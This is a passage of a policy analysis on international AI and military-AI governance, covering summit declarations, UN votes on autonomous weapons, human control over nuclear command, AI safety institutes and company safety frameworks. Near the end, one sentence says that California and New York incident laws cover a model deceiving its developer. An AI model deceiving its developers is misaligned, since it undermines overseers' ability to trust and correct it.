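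Support for the summit series has fallen. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed on the day, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The number had reached 40 when RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, compared it with the totals for The Hague and Seoul. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 countries, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan, but not India or Israel.

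Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Both explanations are plausible, and the American refusal also fits the Trump administration's general dislike of such texts. China endorsed the Call to Action of 2023 and declined only the more detailed Blueprint a year later, although the Reuters report can be read as meaning that it stayed out of both.

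### One officer and 120 targets an hour

Governments use "human control", "human judgment" and "human responsibility" almost interchangeably in speeches, but the same weapon can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Suppose an army's AI system watches a city through drones and proposes 120 targets an hour, and one officer has to approve every strike. Checking a target properly takes her ten minutes, because she has to study the images, find out who else is in the building and weigh the likely civilian deaths. To keep up with the system, she would have to decide on each target in 30 seconds.

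Suppose also that one proposal in twenty is wrong, or six an hour. If the officer properly checks six random proposals each hour and approves the rest, she can expect to find one mistake every three hours and twenty minutes, out of the 20 wrong targets the system proposes in that time.

Human responsibility requires that a person or a state answer for the strikes. The army could meet this standard even if the officer approved all 120 targets without checking them, as long as its rules named her or her commander as responsible. The standard gives them a reason to be careful, but they would be held to account only after people had died. A prosecutor might also struggle to convict either of them, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an officer who trusted the system might have had neither.

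Human judgment requires someone to think about whether an attack is right. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each target does little more than press a button. But a commander can also exercise judgment in advance. This works well over open sea, where speed matters and civilians are few, so a naval commander might decide to let a system shoot down incoming missiles by itself. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each target. Advance judgment works badly in a city, because civilians move between buildings after the commander has decided.

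Human control requires that people can direct, limit and stop the system. The officer has control if she can slow the system to six proposals an hour, confine it to one district or call off a strike. She could have all these powers and still exercise no judgment, because if she doesn't know which of the 120 buildings is a school, she can't tell which strike to call off.

The army would meet all three standards by limiting the system to the speed at which it can be properly checked. But the army would then lose most of the speed it bought the system for, which is largely why governments prefer vaguer wording.

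The February 2025 declaration would not stop the officer, because she is not "completely" outside the process. The A Coruña text is stricter on this case, because her system is a decision aid that, at 30 seconds per target, effectively replaces her judgment. The signers also list training and fatigue among the factors that should determine how closely people are involved. But the list also includes "the risks and benefits involved", so an army could argue that speed was worth the errors.

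Summaries of summit statements often replace the agreed standard with a different one. The A Coruña text does not contain the phrase "human control", but a summary that The Straits Times labels as AI-generated describes it as emphasising "human control over AI weapons". The governments in Seoul agreed on "appropriate human involvement", but the Spanish Foreign Ministry wrote that the Seoul Blueprint covered "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners use.

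### Votes in the General Assembly

Recorded votes in the General Assembly show opposition more clearly than a list of endorsers does. Resolutions on weapons go to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
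| December 2024 | Military AI | 159 | 2 | 5 | North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| December 2025 | Military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
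| October 2026, First Committee only | Autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | Not reported | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States changed its position the most, supporting both resolutions in 2024, under Joe Biden, and opposing both a year later. Israel moved from abstaining to opposing on autonomous weapons. Russia has voted against every resolution on autonomous weapons, starting with the first, in 2023.

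China has been more cautious than its speeches on human control might suggest. It abstained from voting on autonomous weapons in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), and again in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Several states on Russia's borders or close to the war in Ukraine also abstained in 2024, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Of those six, only Poland abstained again in 2025.

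The resolutions' requests have also changed. The December 2025 resolution called on states to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". The October 2026 resolution called for the negotiations themselves, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports, and it still drew 163 votes in committee. The totals come from different stages, so a difference of one or two votes means nothing, but the resolution kept its support when its wording became firmer.

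The resolution on military AI asks for much less. Its main new element in 2025 was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, and a sponsor told the committee that "we do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. Three days of talks would hardly restrict a country's army, so the American vote against the resolution looks like opposition to having the UN deal with the subject at all.

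A vote in favour can also overstate a government's commitment. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the draft then under discussion. Three months later, nearly four times as many voted for the resolution.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. They need not use AI, and a remotely piloted drone is not one of them. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The same expert talks produced agreement on elements of possible rules, but not on whether those rules should be binding.

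That question went to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a treaty to prohibit or restrict such weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and any of the convention's 128 parties could have blocked it because decisions required consensus.

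The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention's existing rules.

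Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a legal advocacy group, said governments were "pushing the can down the road". Nakamitsu has a point, since the parties had previously discussed only elements of an instrument and have now told experts to write one. But Fihn's complaint is hard to dismiss, because the consensus rule will still apply in 2028 and nothing in the compromise makes the three main opponents more likely to agree.

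Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments frustrated by the convention's consensus rule did this for the treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The UN General Assembly can also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, although 119 UN members voted for a resolution supporting it in December 2025. A treaty on autonomous weapons that began in the same way might stigmatise them and discourage exports, but it would not bind the armies most likely to build them.

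### Whether existing law is enough

Nobody in this dispute claims that autonomous weapons are outside the law. Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and the United States has preferred national rules and non-binding principles. The case for their view runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including one that uses AI.
2. It already forbids weapons and attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants.
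3. A weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict or limit is therefore already unlawful.
4. Governments should apply this law better, not write more of it.

Supporters can also argue that AI may help armies obey the law. The A Coruña signers wrote that it can "improve the protection of civilians" and support "better-informed decision-making". A broad ban might also cover systems that defend ships or cities against missiles, and a definition agreed in 2028 could be out of date by 2035.

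The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that a person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Many of these weapons usually behave as expected, but not always, and existing law has no rule on how much the person must know.

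The case of the officer with 120 targets shows what such a treaty could settle. The law requires her to take "feasible" precautions. Her army could argue that a ten-minute check is not feasible because the enemy would have moved by then. A critic could answer that the army made the check unfeasible by buying a system that works so fast. Both readings of the law are defensible. Governments review the legality of their own weapons, usually in secret, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about this system without learning each other's reasons. A treaty could require a minimum time for each check or forbid such systems in towns.

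The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently is a good precedent for being specific. Governments agreed to it before any army had used such lasers widely. The older rule against unnecessary suffering arguably prohibited them already, but the explicit ban removed the doubt.

Some governments also object to autonomous weapons even if they comply fully with humanitarian law. In 2023 Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. On this view, a machine should not decide to kill a soldier even if it never makes a mistake. Existing law has no explicit rule against this, so supporters of this view need a new one.

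The best argument against a treaty is that it would be hard to enforce. Autonomy depends mostly on software, and an army could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous with an update that no inspector would see. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". Each would be safer if all accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to keep them. A treaty solves such a problem only if the parties can verify each other's compliance. This objection is weaker against rules about how people use a weapon, because investigators can sometimes reconstruct that afterwards from records. It also applies to relying on existing law, since compliance with existing law is no easier to verify.

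The UN human rights office has warned that if states do not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could acquire them. A treaty would not stop a gang from modifying a commercial drone, but it could require states to control sales of more capable systems.

Even a bad outcome in this dispute would mostly mean more civilians killed in wars that are already being fought. Autonomous weapons are usually aimed at vehicles, buildings and small groups of people, and they would threaten humanity's survival only indirectly, for example by starting a war between nuclear powers. According to Africanews, Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups frame these weapons as an "existential" issue. They use the word to express how gravely they regard a machine's decision to kill.

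### Decisions to use nuclear weapons

A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, so the use of AI in nuclear command is the clearest link between these military texts and catastrophic risk. AI could make such a war more likely even if only humans can order a launch. Software could mistake a harmless event for an attack, or shorten the time people have to discover the mistake.

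In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles, and he reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. If software had checked the signals first and reported to his superiors that an attack was nearly certain, they would still have decided how to respond, but they would have been much less likely to decide correctly.

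Pledges about human control therefore depend on what people promise to control:

| Date | Who | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2024 | Endorsers of the Seoul Blueprint, including the United States | The same actions |
| 16 November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
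| December 2025 | 118 members of the General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| October 2026 | India | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |

Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima, in matching accounts of their last meeting while both were presidents. The statement mattered because China had not joined the 2022 pledge by the three Western powers. It and India's are the narrowest of the five. Both governments could comply with it and still let AI write the warning on which a president has ten minutes to act. The 2022 pledge covers that warning because it informs the president's decision.

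Mexico and other states raised the question in the UN General Assembly's First Committee in 2025. They worried that technical faults in AI could lead to accidental use of nuclear weapons, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The full Assembly adopted their resolution that December. The resolution "demanded" human control and oversight of the whole command system until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, which is unusually strong wording for a body that can only recommend.

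Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted against: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China, India and Pakistan did not, though the UN's account does not list the 44 members that abstained.

The votes are good evidence that Britain, France and the United States do not want the Assembly to supervise their nuclear command systems, but poor evidence about how they run those systems or whether they want machines to launch missiles. Three years before the vote, Britain and France had promised something close to what the resolution demands. They may have disliked taking instructions from states without nuclear weapons, the sentence about eliminating such weapons, or the prospect of questions about secret systems. In the United States, a law that Congress passed in December 2024 similarly makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle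 of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

Russia is harder to judge because it has joined none of the pledges in the table. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to make retaliation possible if an attack kills the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still have to take the last step before a launch. Russia publishes little about the system, so outsiders cannot tell whether newer software has changed that.

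Joint wording on the subject has since weakened. The Seoul Blueprint has a clause on nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text of February 2026 does not mention them, although three nuclear powers endorsed it. Its nearest equivalent is a request that states consider crisis communication to reduce "unintended escalation".

Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that nuclear decisions "must rest with humans – not machines", as Mishra reports. In October 2026 an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, told a UN disarmament debate that India supports "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) called his statement a "sharp warning", but the quoted words are milder. Tewari said only that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions".

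Biden left office two months after the meeting in Lima, and nothing obliges his successor to keep the promise. After Trump and Xi met in November 2026, Bessent described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Either of his two versions would cover a nuclear strike, but neither would clearly cover the warnings that lead to one.

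## Whether governments have done what they signed

The summit statements, like Biden's promise to Xi, are not binding, but governments can still do what they agreed to. The clearest results so far are a scientific report, a network of testing institutes and a set of company safety documents.

### Three effects a statement can have

A summit statement can lead a government to keep a promise, change its national policy, or face new expectations from others. Showing each effect requires different evidence, and any one can occur without the others.

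A reader can check whether a government kept a promise by comparing the wording with what happened by the deadline. This is easy if the government promised to publish a report, but almost impossible if it promised to deepen understanding, because any conference would count as doing so.

A change in national policy (a new law, budget or agency) can follow a declaration without being caused by it. Suppose a country signs a declaration in May and sets up an AI testing agency in November. Its officials may have planned the agency in January, and the government may have signed because it already had that plan. Or a startling new model released in March may have prompted both decisions. A cabinet paper citing the declaration would be better evidence of a link than timing alone, and so would finding that signers set up agencies while similar countries that didn't sign do not.

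The order of events can also hide a summit's influence. Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in a London speech before the Bletchley summit, so the summit's declaration can't have caused it. But hosting the summit may have led the government to create the institute, because a host wants something to announce.

A statement has changed expectations when people who never signed it start judging others by it. A regulator might copy one of its terms, or a company that didn't sign might follow its practices anyway. This can happen even if some signers break their commitments, since critics can accuse a company of missing a deadline only if it had accepted one.

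### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The full report followed in January 2025, and a second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026.

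Governments therefore kept this promise, and the link to the summit is unusually clear because they commissioned the report there. Its effect on policy is much less clear. Bengio presented the second edition in New Delhi after negotiators had settled the declaration's wording on security, so it came too late to affect that text. Officials who draft national rules may still use the report, but this would be hard for outsiders to see.

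The second edition also cites studies of whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments and of how good their safety frameworks are.

### The institutes and their network

On 21 November 2024 in San Francisco, government institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the research network that the Bletchley signers had resolved to support. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) cited the Seoul Statement of Intent, the annex to the leaders' declaration, as its basis, which is better evidence of the summit's influence than timing alone.

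The evidence is weaker for the national institutes. Britain announced its institute before Bletchley, and Kamala Harris announced the American one on the day of the declaration, so both governments must have made their plans before they signed it.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported. Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the "re-focus" to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* states that the aim is to strengthen the science behind evaluation. The British and American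 institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names that year.

The network met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers four tasks:

- defining what a test is for and choosing suitable benchmarks;
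- making results from different tests comparable;
- drawing out the best performance a model is capable of;
- keeping logs and finding errors in the test itself.

Members also published short papers on unsettled questions. Canada's institute argued for being open about test methods but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to first ask which decision a test will inform.

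The network still had ten members at that meeting, including the United States. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI but seems to accept shared measurement. China and India are not members.

The name change may matter less than it seems, because governments cannot agree on capability thresholds without comparable tests. But the work has become narrower. In 2024 the members also wanted to suggest ways of reducing the risks, whereas the new guidance covers how to run a test and does not specify which results would be too dangerous.

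### How many companies published a safety framework

On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on behalf of 16 companies, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Four more companies joined later. The UK government's official page, also titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that officials added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

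The companies promised to assess the severe risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not keep a risk below its threshold, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Each company was to publish, by the Paris summit, a safety framework setting this out.

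METR (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. An earlier version of METR's list had 11, with Nvidia's missing and xAI's still a draft. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also reported 12 in May, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed 12 in December.

The number of companies that had not published a framework depends on how strictly the promise is read. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* put it at eight of the 20. METR listed six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. It put IBM and Samsung in a separate group, because IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Neither document is the promised framework for severe risks.

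The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai had still not published safety frameworks 16 months after the deadline. The index covers only seven of the 20 signatories, so it doesn't show whether the other four companies on METR's list had published theirs.

Twelve of the 20 companies have published frameworks, but that count overstates what the pledge achieved because three of them had frameworks before the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that the commitments drew on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Of the other 17 companies, nine (53 per cent) published a framework after the summit.

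Companies that did not sign offer a rough comparison. The Future of Life Institute's index covers two of them, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and neither had published a framework. Five of the seven signatories in the index had, or two of four if the three early adopters are excluded. Those two, Meta and xAI, are American and the two non-signatories are Chinese, so differences in national law or investor pressure could explain the gap. Six companies are also far too few to show whether signing made a difference.

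### What the published frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

These marks are low partly because the comparison is with industries that have had decades to learn. The researchers therefore also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found among its competitors, and got 54 per cent, triple the median. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also assessed only documents, so a company might be more or less careful in practice than on paper.

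Many frameworks leave the crucial decisions open. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps like pausing development, and several measure risk relative to their competitors. If each company may accept slightly more risk because the others do, they can all lower their standards together without breaking a promise.

The pledge to hold back a dangerous model has also weakened. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped promises to pause on their own, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute is a campaign group and judges companies severely. Its seven reviewers gave xAI's safety framework a D, and gave Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework, a D minus. The reviewers thought that publishing a framework had made little difference by itself.

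Outsiders mostly can't tell whether a company follows its framework. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of theirs into practice, but this is their own account. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* recommends outside reviews of compliance and names Anthropic and G42 as companies that had committed to commission them.

The earlier promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 show the same problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. On protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model, the average score was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure public evidence more than security, because a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero.

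### The New Delhi commitments

Companies made two further promises, the Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI among the participants. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* adds the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

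The statistics are meant to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Neither the promise on statistics nor the one on languages deals with catastrophic harm. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise on languages the first of its kind but notes that it is not binding.

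The accounts from February to April 2026 describe what the companies promised, but not what they had delivered. A few months is a short time to design tests in many languages, so the lack of reported results is weak evidence of failure. Usage statistics would be ambiguous evidence of success, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both published research in 2025 on how people use their models and might have published more without the New Delhi promise. Test results in a language that a company had never covered would be more convincing.

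### Compliance scores from the G7 and the G20

Researchers at the University of Toronto regularly check whether members of the G7 and G20 keep their summit promises. They select some of the promises, search public sources for relevant action, and give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. They convert the average into a percentage with the formula 50 × (average + 1).

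A score of 50 per cent can therefore mean that every member partly kept the promise, or that half kept it fully and the rest did nothing.

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports that G7 members scored an average of 92 per cent for keeping their promises on AI, compared with 78 per cent on all subjects. He concludes that governments do what their leaders have promised together. But the AI score covers only four of the 57 promises on AI that G7 leaders made between 2018 and 2024. One of the four was about retraining workers and another about sharing research. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit in Évian, gives an average of 74 per cent for 22 promises on digital subjects, slightly below the G7's overall average.

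The latest G7 results are in the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which covers actions up to 1 June 2026. The two AI promises it assessed were to keep funding programmes that help small firms adopt AI, and to use AI in energy systems. On each, six of the eight members complied fully and two partly, for an average score of 0.75 on a scale from −1 to +1, or 88 per cent.

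One of the vaguest promises received the highest score. In September 2023, G20 leaders said they would "work together to promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave full marks to all 20 members, including Russia and China. To earn them, a member had to promote cooperation and discussion, and even verbal support could count towards cooperation. Argentina's record included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and the UN General Assembly's first AI resolution, which was adopted by consensus.

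A year later, at their Rio de Janeiro summit, G20 leaders made a promise about the transparency of digital platforms. Average compliance with it was 55 per cent at the interim stage, according to the G20 Research Group. The group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* gives an average for all 13 promises assessed from that summit of 64 per cent at the interim stage and 70 per cent at the end.

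| Promise | Average score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| G7, AI, 2018–2023 (four assessed) | 92% | 78% for all G7 subjects |
| G7, digital subjects (22 assessed) | 74% | 78% for all G7 subjects |
| G7, 2025, AI for small firms | 88% | 80% for 20 promises from that summit |
| G7, 2025, AI in energy systems | 88% | 80% for 20 promises from that summit |
| G20, 2023, cooperation and discussion on AI | 100% | 70% for 13 promises from the 2024 summit |
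| G20, 2024, platform transparency (interim) | 55% | 64% for 13 promises at the same stage |

None of these scores covers the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris texts. If analysts applied the G20 rules to the Bletchley signers' resolve to keep up a global dialogue, a government could probably earn full marks just by sending a minister to the next summit. The Seoul ministers' plan to develop shared thresholds was a more useful promise but would score much worse, so a high score can mean that a promise was easy to keep.

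Kirton also found that 21 of the 24 AI promises made at the Charlevoix summit in 2018 dealt with risk (88 per cent), compared with 8 of 47 at Kananaskis in 2025 (17 per cent). He counts bias and threats to privacy as risks, so the figures don't measure concern about catastrophe, but they do confirm the change in emphasis that readers have noticed in the texts. Donald Trump was US president at both summits, so a change of president can't alone explain the difference. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 summit missed an opportunity for progress on global AI governance* similarly describes a global shift in attention from safety to innovation and competition.

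### Whether non-binding statements are empty

The case for calling these statements empty is that governments negotiate the wording themselves, so they can limit it to things they already do or can easily do. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom similarly argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. The perfect G20 score fits this argument well.

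Signers tended to fall short when keeping a promise would have meant giving something up. Governments never produced the shared thresholds they had planned in Seoul. Leading companies weakened their promises to pause, and at least six still had not published a framework ten months after the deadline. Signers that missed a promise got bad publicity but no fine.

This argument fits the scientific report and the network less well, because both took money and years of work and still exist. It also doesn't explain why nine companies wrote their first frameworks, unless they would have done so without the Seoul summit.

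Supporters of non-binding statements argue that they prepare the way for law. A voluntary promise leads companies to write documents, experts compare them and work out what a good one contains, and legislators can then require it. Each of these steps has happened with safety frameworks. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson of Britain's AI Security Institute, builds on the Seoul commitments to describe good practice in assessing risks, reducing them and governing the process. METR (2025) later compiled the framework requirements in a California law, SB 53, and in the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

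The change matters most for companies that ignored the voluntary promise. Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it has signed the EU code, which requires it to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

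It is hard to say how much of this is due to Seoul. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and EU negotiators agreed on its main terms in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. California has never signed a summit statement. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, so legislators could have copied the idea directly from the companies. Seoul probably helped by spreading the practice from three companies to twelve, which made it harder for the rest of the industry to call it unworkable. When the company promises were announced, Bengio said that formal regulation would have to back them up.

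In November 2026, the signers of the Paris Call recognised the value of sharing information about incidents. California and New York had passed laws well before then that require developers to report incidents by set deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers have 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if lives are in immediate danger. The laws cover only four kinds of incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has already materialised, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that only exposed files might not have to be reported.

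Voluntary guidelines on nuclear safety did help to produce a treaty. In 1985, the year before the Chernobyl accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency issued guidelines on warning other countries about radioactive releases. The Soviet Union still did not warn its neighbours promptly, but negotiators could build on the guidelines, which helps explain how governments finished the treaty on notification so quickly after the accident.
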